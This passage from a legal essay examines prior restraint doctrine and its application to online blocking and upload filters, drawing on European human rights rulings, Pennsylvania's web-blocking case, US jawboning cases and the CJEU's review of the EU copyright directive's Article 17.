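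Two years later the same court ruled on an injunction against a magazine that was about to attack a candidate for governor of Hokkaido. The court held that the order was not censorship, because a judge had issued it to settle a dispute between private parties. It still treated the order as a prior restraint that needed exceptional grounds, such as a clearly false article and a risk of serious, irreparable harm, and upheld it. By this reasoning, the Chilean film ban would probably not have been censorship either, since judges imposed it at the request of private citizens.

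Experience in Germany and Japan suggests that an absolute ban has a drawback. If judges can't make exceptions to the ban, they can keep a control they consider useful only by deciding that it isn't censorship.

### Europe's "most careful scrutiny"

The European Convention on Human Rights does not ban censorship. Article 10 protects freedom of expression but lets states license broadcasters and cinemas, and it permits restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against governments under the Convention, therefore judges each restraint on its facts.

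The Strasbourg court set out its position in a dispute over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5. In June 1986 the *Observer* and the *Guardian* reported some of the book's contents. On 11 July the Attorney General obtained a temporary injunction against further reports, according to Hansard (1991). The free-speech organisation Article 19 urged the court to adopt the American approach, but it declined (Vargas Penagos, *The digital prior restraint*, 2025).

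In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 does not forbid prior restraints as such, but that their dangers call for "the most careful scrutiny", especially when they affect the press. The court reasoned that news is "a perishable commodity" and that even a short delay may destroy its value. According to Statewatch's *Freedom of expression*, the court found the injunctions justified at first, but not after the book at issue was published in the United States.

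The newspapers therefore had no remedy for the period up to 30 July 1987, which was more than a year and far longer than the order in the Pentagon Papers case lasted. Judge Pekkanen, partly dissenting in *Case of Observer and Guardian v. The United Kingdom* (1991), accepted the principle but would have found a violation in the first year too, which shows that the test leaves judges a good deal of discretion.

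In a 1996 case about another religious film, the Court departed far from the approach in the Chilean ruling. Britain's film board had refused a certificate to *Visions of Ecstasy*, a video with erotic scenes of St Teresa of Avila and the crucified Christ, and nobody could lawfully sell it without one. The Court found no violation. According to the Council of Europe's *‘Prior Restraints’ and Freedom of Expression* (2018), one consideration was that once a video was on sale, people could copy and lend it and so escape any control. Almost everything on the internet is easier to copy than a videotape, so the same reasoning could support checking nearly all of it in advance.

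Governments are more likely to lose in Strasbourg when their procedures are poor. In 2009 the Court ruled against Turkey for suspending entire newspapers for up to a month, even though no judge could know what the future issues would contain. It called this censorship, much as Hughes had in *Near*. In 2013 it ruled against an injunction that stopped the Turkish daily *Cumhuriyet* from repeating a quotation attributed to a presidential candidate. The order was vague, had no time limit and lasted more than ten months, including part of the election. The newspaper could not contest it for over a month.

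### One insulting page and all of Google Sites

The Court applied this approach to the internet in a case brought by Ahmet Yıldırım, who published his academic work on a website hosted by Google Sites. In June 2009 a Turkish criminal court ordered a block on another Google site, whose owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The next day the telecommunications authority told the court that the only way to block that site was to block all of Google Sites. The criminal court agreed, and Yıldırım lost access to his own site.

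Yıldırım at least saw a notice naming the court and the date of the order, so he knew what to challenge. He suggested blocking only the address of the offending page, but the Turkish court refused, relying on the authority's word that this was impossible. Prosecutors dropped the case against the other site's owner in March 2011 because they could not identify him, but Yıldırım still could not reach his own site more than a year later.

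In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated Article 10. A state may impose prior restraints only within a legal framework that tightly controls their scope and lets judges review them effectively. Turkish law did not require judges to ask whether blocking an entire service was necessary, and the judges in this case had not asked. They should have considered, among other things, that the block cut off access to large amounts of unrelated information.

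Later decisions have also pressured companies to remove speech quickly. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the Court let Estonia hold a news portal liable for hateful reader comments that its word filter had missed and that had stayed online for six weeks. Two dissenting judges objected that a duty to remove comments before anyone reports them pushes companies to screen everything, which amounts to a blanket prior restraint. They were describing collateral censorship, in which one party suppresses another's speech for fear of being held liable for it.

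In *Sanchez v. France* (2023) the Court went further. Vargas Penagos quotes its view that "a minimum degree of subsequent moderation or automatic filtering would be desirable" to find clearly unlawful comments quickly. The passage concerns deleting comments within a reasonable time, so it does not clearly endorse blocking them before they appear, but a company worried about liability may see blocking as the safer way to comply. The Court also wrote that social networks necessarily have certain obligations. It returned to that point in July 2025 in *Google LLC and Others v. Russia*, where it ruled against Russia for penalising Google over YouTube videos that the company had not taken down. The Court is wary of governments that order speech to be blocked, but it also expects large services to police what their users write.

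### What counts as "before", and who counts as a censor

The four systems differ most on points that hardly mattered when a censor read manuscripts.

| System | Is the ban absolute? | Who can breach it? | Before what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Convention | Yes, except to protect children at public entertainments | The state, including its courts | Before the public has access |
| Germany | Yes | State agencies | Before production or distribution |
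| Japan | Yes | Administrative bodies, but not judges | Before publication, including publication abroad |
| European Convention | No | The state, which must also protect people from private interference | Before publication, or before a court has ruled on the merits |

The time before publication could last months for a seventeenth-century book. For the tenant's message about the building inspector, it lasts a fraction of a second between pressing send and the neighbours receiving it, which is still long enough for a filter to act. Heldt argues that upload filters, which check material before other users can see it, intervene at exactly the stage the German ban covers. If a government agency ran the chat filter and every message had to pass it before appearing, the filter would closely resemble the procedure the ban was written to prevent.

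If the agency's software let the message appear and deleted it one second later, this would not be censorship under the German definition, even though few neighbours, if any, would have read it. A rule that depends on whether deletion comes before or after publication works badly when the two are a second apart.

The Strasbourg approach avoids this problem. Yıldırım's site was already online when Turkey blocked it, but the Court still called the block a prior restraint because no court had yet ruled on the merits. This is close to Justice Powell's view in the Pittsburgh newspaper case. Under this approach, the deleted message and the blocked message raise the same issue. But almost no dispute over a chat message reaches a judge, so nearly every automatic deletion would count as a prior restraint. Vargas Penagos, who defines prior restraint along these lines, acknowledges the criticism that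 such broad use can make the term unintelligible.

These bans do little to help the tenant if a private company runs the filter. The Council of Europe defines prior restraints as "State actions", and most German scholars hesitate to extend their ban to private conduct. But Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, argues that a contract can justify filtering only for people who are party to it and have agreed to the filter. He adds that the state may have a duty to keep important communication services free from controls that resemble censorship. On his view, the neighbours would have to agree to the filter as well as the tenant, although in practice all of them have probably accepted the same terms of service.

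The European Convention offers a less direct route, through a complaint against the state rather than the company. Governments must protect freedom of expression against private interference as well as their own, so the tenant could complain that the law provided no safeguards against wrongful blocking. The wording of Article 13 of the American Convention goes a little further, because a separate paragraph forbids indirect restrictions on expression, including the abuse of "private controls" over equipment used to spread information. A dominant chat service might fit that description, but the tenant would have to show abuse, and one mistaken block is unlikely to be enough.

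The tenant has a stronger legal position if the company filters because a government wants it to. Heldt cites German scholars who hold that the state may not outsource censorship by demanding it from private firms or penalising firms that refuse. If a law requires the filtering, the tenant can challenge that law in court. But if officials only persuade the company to adopt a voluntary code, the company still blocks the message and can attribute the decision to its own rules.

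## Pennsylvania's web-blocking law and government pressure on private companies

In 2002 Pennsylvania began using private companies to block web pages, both through a law and through official letters that the state later described as voluntary. Under the law, the Internet Child Pornography Act, the state attorney general could notify an internet service provider of child sexual abuse images. The provider then had five business days to cut off its Pennsylvania customers' access to them, even if someone else hosted the images abroad. A first offence carried a $5,000 fine, and a third could bring seven years in prison. No state had previously tried to make a provider criminally liable for material it merely carried.

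The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, sued with the American Civil Liberties Union of Pennsylvania and a small provider. The plaintiffs did not dispute that the targeted pages were illegal, but objected that the blocks also cut off lawful pages. In 2004, after a twelve-day trial, federal judge Jan DuBois struck the law down in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert*.

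The Act let a prosecutor obtain a blocking order by showing probable cause, the same standard as for an arrest. The judge heard only the prosecutor's side, and nobody had to tell the website's owner before or afterwards. The state usually skipped even this procedure. It applied for only one court order, against the provider WorldCom. In all other cases, the attorney general's agents decided for themselves that a page was illegal and sent the provider an "informal notice". A lawyer for AOL had suggested an informal route because the providers wanted to avoid court orders that carried criminal penalties. The agents sent about 470 notices between April 2002 and September 2003, covering some 376 web addresses. The office had a doctor confirm that the people in the pictures were minors before it sought the WorldCom order, but it never did this for the notices.

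### How the blocks reached innocent sites

Before a browser can fetch a page, it looks up the site's name in an online directory, the domain name system. The directory returns the numerical address of the computer that holds the site. A provider can interfere with the lookup, with all traffic to that computer, or with the request for one page:

- In DNS filtering, the provider changes its own directory so that the site's name leads nowhere. This blocks every page under that name, including strangers' pages if the site hosts many people's work. Customers who use a different directory can still get through.
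- In IP filtering, the provider discards everything sent to the computer's numerical address. This blocks every site on that computer. In October 2003 at least half of all domain names shared an address with fifty or more others.
- In URL filtering, the provider reads each request and discards only those for the forbidden page. This spares the innocent pages, but no provider in the case could do it across its whole network. A Verizon engineer put the cost for that company at "well into seven figures".

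The providers mostly used IP filtering, DNS filtering or both. DuBois found that they had blocked about 1,190,000 innocent sites, more than 3,000 for each address the state had targeted. This rough estimate excludes more than 500,000 other sites that Verizon cut off by blocking a single Spanish hosting service. Each block affected only the blocking provider's customers, but AOL could not limit its blocks to Pennsylvania and applied them worldwide.

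Laura Blain ran websites for a community centre and a charter school in rural Pennsylvania. In July 2003 a local internet provider, Epix, received a notice about someone else's page and blocked an IP address that her two sites shared with more than 15,000 others. Nobody told her, and she spent days testing the sites with their hosting company before she thought to call Epix. The town had just restored the centre's funding, and she feared that a missing website would damage relations with the officials who controlled the money.

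Blocks also stayed in place after the reasons for them were gone. The attorney general's office checked after thirty days whether a page was still blocked, but not whether it was still illegal. By the time of the trial, forty-five of the targeted sites no longer existed. The Center for Democracy & Technology bought one lapsed address that a notice had targeted and put up a page about the lawsuit. A buyer unaware of the case would have had no way to find out that a provider was blocking the address.

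### Why DuBois found a prior restraint

Pennsylvania argued that it was not responsible for the blocking of innocent sites, because the providers had chosen the blunt methods. DuBois answered by citing a 2000 Supreme Court case about a federal law that required cable operators either to scramble sexually explicit channels fully or to show them only at night. Because scrambling was unreliable, most operators moved the programmes to the night to be safe. The Court attributed the resulting loss of daytime speech to the law. By the same reasoning, a provider facing criminal penalties would sensibly choose the method most certain to satisfy the state.

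The state also suggested that providers could ask the company hosting a page to take it down. The attorney general's office did this in more than seventy cases, and every host complied. DuBois still thought a provider could reasonably refuse to let its criminal liability depend on another company's cooperation. But the office's success suggests that the state could often have gotten the images removed by asking hosts directly, without affecting other sites. The state had no evidence that the blocking had reduced child abuse, and anyone determined to see the images could get around it.

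DuBois acknowledged that the case did not fit the usual definition of prior restraint, because the pages were already online. He called the scheme an administrative prior restraint because it took material out of circulation before a court had heard both sides and made a final ruling. Pennsylvania replied that a provider could contest the block at its criminal trial. DuBois pointed out that the speech disappears when the order is issued, long before any trial, and that a provider has little reason to fight for a website it has no business relationship with. Only WorldCom had insisted on a court order. The state obtained one and named the company in a press release the next day, and WorldCom complied within a week.

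DuBois also compared the blocks to the injunction in *Near*. Minnesota had banned future issues of a newspaper because of past ones, and a Pennsylvania block similarly stopped whatever appeared at an address next. This comparison comes closer to the ordinary meaning of prior restraint, because it concerns words that nobody has yet published.

The ruling comes from one trial court, and DuBois judged the law by the technology of 2004. If URL filtering had been cheap, internet providers would have blocked far fewer innocent sites and that part of the case against the law would have been much weaker, but the lack of a hearing would have been just as serious.

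### Where persuasion becomes a threat

Pennsylvania said its notices were not coercive. Early versions told providers they "must" block a page within five business days. In 2003 the office changed "must" to "should", but added that it would seek a court order against any provider that failed to comply. AOL treated the notices as orders.

The leading case on such letters is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island's Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth wrote to book distributors, listing titles it considered objectionable and asking them to "cooperate" by withdrawing them. The letters mentioned that the attorney general would act if they did not. One distributor stopped supplying the listed books and sent staff to collect unsold copies from shops. No law required this, but the Supreme Court held that people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and it called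 the arrangement a prior administrative restraint. Officials could still give distributors genuine advice on how to stay within the law. DuBois thought Pennsylvania's notices were worse than Rhode Island's letters because they came directly from law enforcement and used stronger language.

The Supreme Court considered government pressure on private companies again in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with the group. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but not in a way that a reasonable person would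 understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

A speaker who sues over a government threat must also show that the threat caused the harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue because they could not trace the restrictions on their own posts to the officials. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating such posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts took place. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

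In *Rosado v. Bondi* (2026), the plaintiffs had much better evidence. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group with nearly 100,000 members who reported sightings of federal immigration agents around Chicago. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026), a strongly opinionated account that quotes the ruling at length, reports that Facebook had removed only five of the group's thousands of posts and tens of thousands of comments, and had told Rosado that these did not count against the group. In October 2025 an activist publicly asked Attorney General Pamela Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem to act. Two days later Facebook disabled the group, and Bondi announced that it had done so "following outreach" from the Justice Department. Apple removed Eyes Up, an app for documenting the agents' activity, after similar pressure.

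On 17 April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso ruled that the officials had probably violated the First Amendment. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Trump Admin In Battle Over ICE Monitoring Tools* quotes his finding that they "demanded, rather than requested" the removals. Both companies had earlier reviewed the material and found that it met their rules, so it was hard to believe that they had acted independently. The group's existing posts were already public, but disabling the group also prevented its members from posting there in the future, much as Minnesota's injunction prevented the *Saturday Press* from publishing.

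Alonso ordered the government to stop the pressure but could not order the companies to reverse their decisions. *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that restoring the group and the app is up to the companies' own editorial judgment. ("Jawboning" means informal pressure by officials.) In November 2026, more than a year after Facebook disabled the group, the government settled and the injunction became permanent, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026).

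Governments of both parties have been accused of pressuring private companies to suppress speech. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert, 2026) notes that President Trump had condemned such pressure in an executive order on the day he returned to office. Rosado could link the removal to the government partly because Bondi had boasted about it. If an official makes the same demand in a private phone call, the speaker's case is much more like *Murthy*.

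### Balkin's argument

In *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018), law professor Jack Balkin argues that pressuring companies has become a normal way for governments to regulate speech. Governments used to regulate speech mainly by threatening speakers with fines or prison. They still do this, but they now also target the companies that carry speech, such as social networks, search engines and payment services. The triangle consists of governments, these companies and the people who use them.

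This arrangement encourages collateral censorship, which the dissenting judges in *Delfi* warned about. Balkin credits Meyerson with inventing the term. A newspaper is also liable for what its reporters write, but it chose to publish their work and has an interest in defending it. A chat company has no such interest in the tenant's accusation against the building inspector. Deleting the message costs the company almost nothing, while a successful libel suit could be expensive. A company that is liable for its users' messages will therefore delete many that are true.

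Balkin argues that this revives, in digital form, the licensing of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. When a company blocks a person's post, that person cannot speak until someone at the company or an algorithm gives permission, and the company may not owe them a hearing or a prompt answer.

Balkin acknowledges two differences from historical prior restraints. Companies remove some material only after it has appeared briefly, and a private firm trying to avoid liability makes the decision, not an official. The second difference matters more, and Balkin answers that the state is pressuring the firm. His argument is therefore strongest where that pressure exists, and it gives much less reason to call a filter a prior restraint when a company adopts it simply because its customers dislike abuse.

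The Pennsylvania evidence mostly supports his account of companies' incentives. Providers kept blocks in place for months without checking them, and nearly all complied without a court order. But AOL twice objected to blocking large hosting services because doing so would also block hundreds of thousands of other sites, and the attorney general's office let it leave the services unblocked.

Governments can also offer rewards. In the abstract of an earlier article, posted on the blog Balkinization, Balkin writes that they may trade legal immunity for cooperation, and that companies that want an easy relationship with officials may help without being threatened. American copyright law includes such a trade. A service that hosts files can generally avoid paying damages for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. It can do this without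 investigating whether the complaint is right.

Mulligan (2013), in *Technological Intermediaries and Freedom of the Press*, goes further than Balkin and treats rules that encourage collateral censorship as prior restraints in themselves. She argues that companies carrying speech need near-complete immunity because a government can otherwise silence authors by threatening the companies. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 statute, already shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users write, though not from copyright claims. But broad immunity means an injured person can sue only the author. If the accusation against the inspector is false and the tenant is anonymous or has no money, the inspector may have no practical remedy.

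### The filter nobody ordered

American courts treat a company that filters for its own reasons differently, and such a company can claim to be exercising free speech itself. Peters, in *Machine Manipulation*, traces this idea to a 1974 Supreme Court case about a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had attacked. The Court struck down the law because choosing what goes into a newspaper is a matter of "editorial control and judgment". It later protected a utility company's newsletter and a parade organiser's choice of marchers on similar grounds.

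In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to social media. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws covered. But a majority explained that a platform engages in its own expression when it follows its own standards to select and arrange other people's posts in a feed such as Facebook's, and that a state can't interfere with that expression just to produce what the state considers a better balance of views.

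*Moody* does not settle what happens to the tenant. The Court distinguished curated feeds from services such as direct messaging, where the analysis might be different. People who read a message in a neighbourhood chat are unlikely to think that the company selected it for them, so the company has a weaker claim that deleting it expresses the company's own views. If that claim failed, a legislature would have more freedom to regulate the filter, but the tenant would still gain no constitutional right against the company.

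Enrique Armijo, in the *William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal*, accepts that automated moderation is protected speech and that users have no better claim against a machine's decision than against a human moderator's. But he thinks screening posts before they appear works much like a prior restraint. Users get no notice before the decision and no reasons that an ordinary person could understand. The software also inevitably blocks permitted speech, a fault that would normally be enough to make a law unconstitutional. Armijo therefore wants users to have many of the notice and procedural rights that the First Amendment requires of governments, the best-known being the *Freedman* safeguards. In the chat, that might mean telling the tenant at once which rule the message broke and having a person review it while it is still relevant to the neighbours.

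These positions are hard to combine, because if moderation is protected speech, a law that forces companies to explain and review their decisions may be unconstitutional. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, concludes that most laws regulating moderation are likely to fail, because since the 1970s the Supreme Court has come to value editorial autonomy over the free circulation of information. Mei regrets this and warns that the First Amendment is turning into "a generalized veto on governance itself". *Moody* leaves a little more room for such laws. Texas also required platforms to explain individual removals, and the Court told the lower courts to ask whether such requirements unduly burden a platform's expression. A short automatic notice might pass that test where a detailed written explanation of every decision would not. Companies can also adopt Armijo's safeguards voluntarily.

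Peters challenges the starting point, arguing that an AI editor deserves less protection than a human one because it does not serve First Amendment values such as self-government and personal autonomy. One reason he gives is that platforms use AI to manipulate their users' behaviour and preferences. This objection applies mainly to the systems he writes about, which recommend posts, and has little force against a filter that deletes swear words.

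His other reason does apply to filters. By AI he means software whose decisions were not meaningfully determined in advance by its programmers. He argues that a company that relies on such software has handed over the judgment that the law protects. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*, asking whether anyone has made an expressive choice if a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leaves it to decide what that means.

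The objection is weaker when the company decides what counts as a violation, labels the examples and sets the cut-off, since those are human choices even if nobody reviews each result. Newspaper owners also delegate to editors they do not supervise closely. Reducing the protection would not necessarily help speakers, because a state that could limit filters more easily might also find it easier to require them. However, a law requiring companies to suppress lawful speech could still be challenged under the users' own First Amendment rights, as Pennsylvania's was.

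### A scale of government involvement

The same deleted message can therefore raise very different legal questions, depending on why the company deleted it. The positions below are ordered from most to least government involvement.

| Why the company blocks | Example | What a speaker in the United States can do |
|---|---|---|
| A law or court order requires it | Pennsylvania's Act and the WorldCom order | Challenge the law or order, even though a private company did the blocking |
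| Officials threaten the company | Rhode Island's letters, Pennsylvania's notices, *Rosado* | Sue the officials, but only with evidence of the threat and of its effect |
| The company wants to avoid liability or keep an immunity | Copyright takedowns | Challenge the law behind the incentive, with uncertain prospects because the company makes each decision |
| Officials ask, without a threat | What the government said it was doing in *Murthy* | Very little, since officials are allowed to persuade |
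| The company chooses to | The curated feeds in *Moody* | Complain to the company or leave. A law restricting the company's choice may violate its own speech rights. |

The scale measures the government's responsibility, not how much speech is lost. A popular service that voluntarily adopts a careless filter could silence more people than a narrow court order would.

It can also be hard to tell whether a company acted on its own judgment or under government pressure. The Justice Department demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, another app for reporting immigration agents, and Apple did so. In September 2026 the company told a lawmaker that it had acted for safety reasons. AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026) is sceptical of this explanation, since Apple was never likely to admit giving in to the government. Both motives may have played a part.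 Only Apple's managers and the officials who contacted them know, and the app's developer would probably have to sue to find out.

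## Upload filters in the European Union

It can be hard to prove that a government caused a private company to block something. The European Union's highest court readily found that a 2019 copyright directive causes platforms to block uploads, although its text never mentions filters. The directive makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing copies that their users upload, but excuses platforms that try hard enough to keep such copies out. In practice, they need upload filters, which are software that checks a file before other users can see it.

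In the closing debate in March 2019, as Vargas Penagos recounts, European Commission vice-president Andrus Ansip conceded that big platforms already used upload filters and said that rejecting the directive would not end their use. He argued that the directive would at least give people a right to contest removals.

### What Article 17 requires

The relevant part of the directive is Article 17. It covers commercial services that exist largely to give the public access to copyrighted works uploaded by users, such as YouTube. It doesn't cover non-profit encyclopedias, online marketplaces or private cloud storage. Under the earlier rules, a platform could usually avoid liability by promptly removing an infringing copy once it knew about it. Article 17 instead treats the platform as publishing the work itself, so it needs a licence from the copyright holder, who is free to refuse. A platform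 without a licence is liable unless it can show that it did all of the following:

1. It made its best efforts to get a licence.
2. It made its best efforts, by high professional standards, to keep out specific works that copyright holders had identified to it in advance.
3. It promptly removed any work that a copyright holder reported, and made its best efforts to stop anyone from uploading that work again.

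Platforms less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million have lighter duties.

To keep a particular song out, a platform has to check every uploaded video for it, and there are too many for staff to watch. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, puts the volume at about 27 million new TikTok videos a day in 2023 and more than 500 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute.

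Software can filter uploads by matching them against known files. The simplest method computes a short code, called a hash, from each forbidden file and looks for the same code among new uploads. This finds exact copies, but changing one pixel of an image may prevent a match. Fingerprinting instead records distinctive features, such as the pattern of sounds in a recording, so it can find a work that someone has trimmed or altered. YouTube's Content ID uses fingerprinting.

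A fingerprint can identify a song or film but not the purpose of its use, so the same ten seconds of film will match whether they come from a pirated copy or a critic's review. In 2021 a police officer in Oakland, California, took advantage of this by playing Taylor Swift's "Blank Space" while activists recorded him. When they questioned him, he said they could film all they liked, but "it can't be posted to YouTube".

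### Poland's challenge

In May 2019 Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to strike out the two duties to prevent uploads, or the whole of Article 17 if the judges could not separate them from the rest. The CJEU rules on EU law and is separate from the human rights court in Strasbourg. Poland argued that platforms would have to check everything before anyone saw it and let algorithms decide what to block, which would inevitably block some lawful material. Even if a platform later restored an upload, the delay could make it worthless. Poland also complained that the law gave platforms "carte blanche" in designing their filters.

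The European Parliament and the Council, which had passed the directive, denied that it restricted expression and said they were not responsible for any restriction. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the judges rejected both defences. They found that platforms had to review uploads in advance and, depending on the number and type of files, had to use automatic tools. At the hearing, neither the institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to these tools. The judges held that this advance review limits freedom of expression and that the limit is "the direct consequence" of the liability rules. Judge DuBois had answered Pennsylvania similarly when the state blamed the internet providers for their choice of blocking method.

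The CJEU then considered whether the EU could justify the restriction. Drawing on the Strasbourg court's ruling in *Yıldırım*, it said that prior restraints require "a particularly tight legal framework". It added that safeguards are even more important when the interference is automated. Poland had proposed keeping only the duties to seek licences and to remove reported works. The judges agreed that this would restrict speech less, but thought it would protect copyright less effectively.

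They upheld Article 17 because of six safeguards:

- It rules out measures that block lawful uploads.
- It guarantees users the right to upload their own material for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody or pastiche, and platforms must tell them about copyright exceptions.
- Platforms have to keep out only works about which copyright holders have given them the relevant and necessary information.
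- It forbids any general duty to monitor. A platform can't be required to block material if it would have to make an independent assessment to find it unlawful.
- Users can complain to the platform and have a person review the decision. They can also go to an out-of-court body or a judge.
- The European Commission has to hold talks with platforms, copyright holders and users, and issue guidance.

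The talks will not help someone whose video is blocked today. The ban on blocking lawful uploads matters most, partly because of its wording. A platform only has to make its "best efforts" to keep infringing works out, but the judges noted that the duty not to block lawful uploads "prescribes a specific result". So if a platform can't do both, it should let the lawful upload through.

The judges also repeated an earlier holding that a filter violates freedom of expression if it might not "distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content, and so could block lawful communications. They did not say how many mistakes a filter may make, but they must have been willing to tolerate some, because a complaints procedure would be pointless if the law expected none. If read literally, the holding would rule out every filter, since any filter could make a mistake.

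In *CJEU decision* (2022), IFPI, the recording industry's trade body, welcomed the ruling as confirmation that the directive strikes a fair balance. Lawyers disagree about what the ruling allows national parliaments to do. Vargas Penagos cites commentary proposing that platforms presume an upload lawful unless it is "manifestly infringing", a phrase from the Commission's non-binding guidance. The IPKat (2022), an intellectual property blog, argued that national laws violate EU law if they presume certain uses lawful or allow blocking only after publication. A presumption of lawfulness seems to fit the ruling better, because a user whose parody is blocked for a week has not received the promised result.

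### How many mistakes are too many

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that users upload 100 million items, which would take less than four days at TikTok's 2023 rate, and that 0.1% of them are unlawful. A filter catches 95% of the unlawful items and wrongly stops 0.5% of the rest:

- There are 100,000 unlawful items, and the filter stops 95,000 of them.
- There are 99,900,000 lawful items, and the filter stops 499,500 of them.
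- It blocks 594,500 items altogether, of which about 84% are lawful.

The filter makes the right decision about more than 99% of uploads, yet most of what it blocks is lawful. This is the same effect as in the earlier example of a million chat messages. The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, the share of lawful items that the filter wrongly stops:

| False-positive rate | Lawful items blocked | All items blocked | Lawful share of what is blocked |
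|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999,000 | 1,094,000 | 91% |
| 0.5% | 499,500 | 594,500 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 194,900 | 51% |
| 0.01% | 9,990 | 104,990 | 10% |
| 0.001% | 999 | 95,999 | 1% |

Whether this filter distinguishes "adequately" between lawful and unlawful uploads depends on which measure a judge uses, and the ruling doesn't settle that. A platform would point out that the filter lets through 99.5% of lawful uploads, while a user would answer that most of the uploads it blocks are lawful.

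The overall error rate also doesn't show whose lawful uploads are blocked. Suppose that 499,500 of the lawful uploads quote or parody a protected work, and that the filter blocks all of them and no other lawful uploads. The false-positive rate is still 0.5% overall, but it is 100% for quotations and parodies. Fingerprinting is likely to fail in roughly this way, because it rarely matches an unrelated video to a protected film but can't recognise a parody of one. The error rate for parodies would therefore be more useful to a judge than the overall rate.

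A platform can reduce these mistakes by blocking only the clearest matches. If this stricter setting caught 70% of the infringing items and wrongly stopped 0.01% of the rest, the filter would block 79,990 items, about 12% of them lawful. But 30,000 infringing items would get through instead of 5,000. Article 17 seems to favour the stricter setting, given the difference between "best efforts" and a "specific result". Platforms, however, have a commercial incentive to choose the looser one, because a film studio is far more likely to sue over a missed copy than a user is over a blocked joke.

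### Whether a better filter would be enough

Emma Llansó (2020) argues in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem* that no improvement in accuracy would remove the basic objection to filtering, because every post would still need clearance before anyone could see it.

A platform could reply that a check does the speaker no harm if it takes a fraction of a second and never stops anything lawful. This is a good reply, so Llansó's objection can't rest on lost speech alone, but it holds only if whoever controls the filter always uses it for the same purpose. Once every upload passes through a filter, the operator can forbid something new by adding fingerprints to a list. The House of Commons had a similar worry about licensers in 1695.

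A perfect filter would also need a settled legal answer to apply, and often there isn't one yet. Whether a video counts as parody is a legal judgment, and the CJEU noted that copyright exceptions vary between member states. Until a court decides, the filter can only predict the outcome. Blocking the video on that prediction suppresses it before a court has ruled, which is the "special vice" that Justice Powell saw in prior restraints.

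Hannah Bloch-Wehba's *Automation in Moderation* (2020) focuses more on how filtering laws change the balance of power. She describes a new style of regulation, with the copyright directive as one example, in which the state demands results and lets companies choose the methods. She expects companies with unclear duties to block too much. Automated checks also produce new records about users and their contacts, which police and intelligence agencies will want. Laws that politicians present as a way to restrain large technology companies end up giving those companies more authority over speech, with little oversight.

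The CJEU's ruling weakens her first point a little, because platforms now have a clear duty to leave lawful uploads alone, but it weakens her other points less. The judges even defended platforms' freedom to choose a method, because it protects their right to run their business. Article 17 may also help the largest companies against new rivals, which lose their lighter treatment after three years and then need a filter too.

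Vargas Penagos accepts that some filters are justified and asks what human rights law should require of them. He would allow voluntary filters for material that can cause severe harm, such as images of child sexual abuse. A company would need stronger reasons to filter lawful material that only breaks its own rules, although he thinks spam filtering could qualify. In every case, the company would have to show that no less intrusive measure would work, and its software would have to recognise content such as journalism about extremism.

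This would be a major change. He cites a study of 131 million restrictions that very large platforms reported to an EU database. The platforms gave illegality as the reason for only 0.2% of them, and their own terms and conditions for the rest. The figures cover all moderation, not just upload filters, but they suggest that he would ask companies for the strongest justification for most restrictions.

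### The case for filtering first

Supporters of filters have a serious practical argument. Chiao and Harel (2023) contrast moderation, which keeps speech from reaching an audience, with later responses such as public condemnation. Later responses do little about an anonymous uploader, and no court system could hear 100,000 copyright cases every four days. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* suggests, however, that even if companies could automate moderation well, it isn't clear that they should. Yet a platform that gave up automation would have to accept far fewer uploads or leave far more unlawful ones online, and the first option would also block a great deal of speech.

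Poland warned that a delayed post may lose its value. Speed also matters to victims' families, because a late removal can be just as useless to them. In March 2019 a gunman broadcast live on Facebook as he murdered fifty-one people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Bloch-Wehba recounts that millions saw the video on Facebook and YouTube while the companies struggled to remove it. Matching could not have stopped the original broadcast, because there was nothing yet to match, but it can stop later copies.

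Filters also spare people some of the work of reviewing horrific material. The digital rights group EFF, which is otherwise critical of automated moderation, says human moderators often do this work for little pay and with devastating effects on their mental health. It adds that the people who label examples for the software face similar conditions.

The last part of the case is that users can appeal. EU law gives them four routes, which Vargas Penagos sets out in detail:

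- They can complain to the platform, which may not decide the complaint by software alone.
- They can go to a certified out-of-court body, free or for a small fee that the platform repays if they win. The platform doesn't have to follow the decision.
- They can complain to a national regulator, which can fine the platform.
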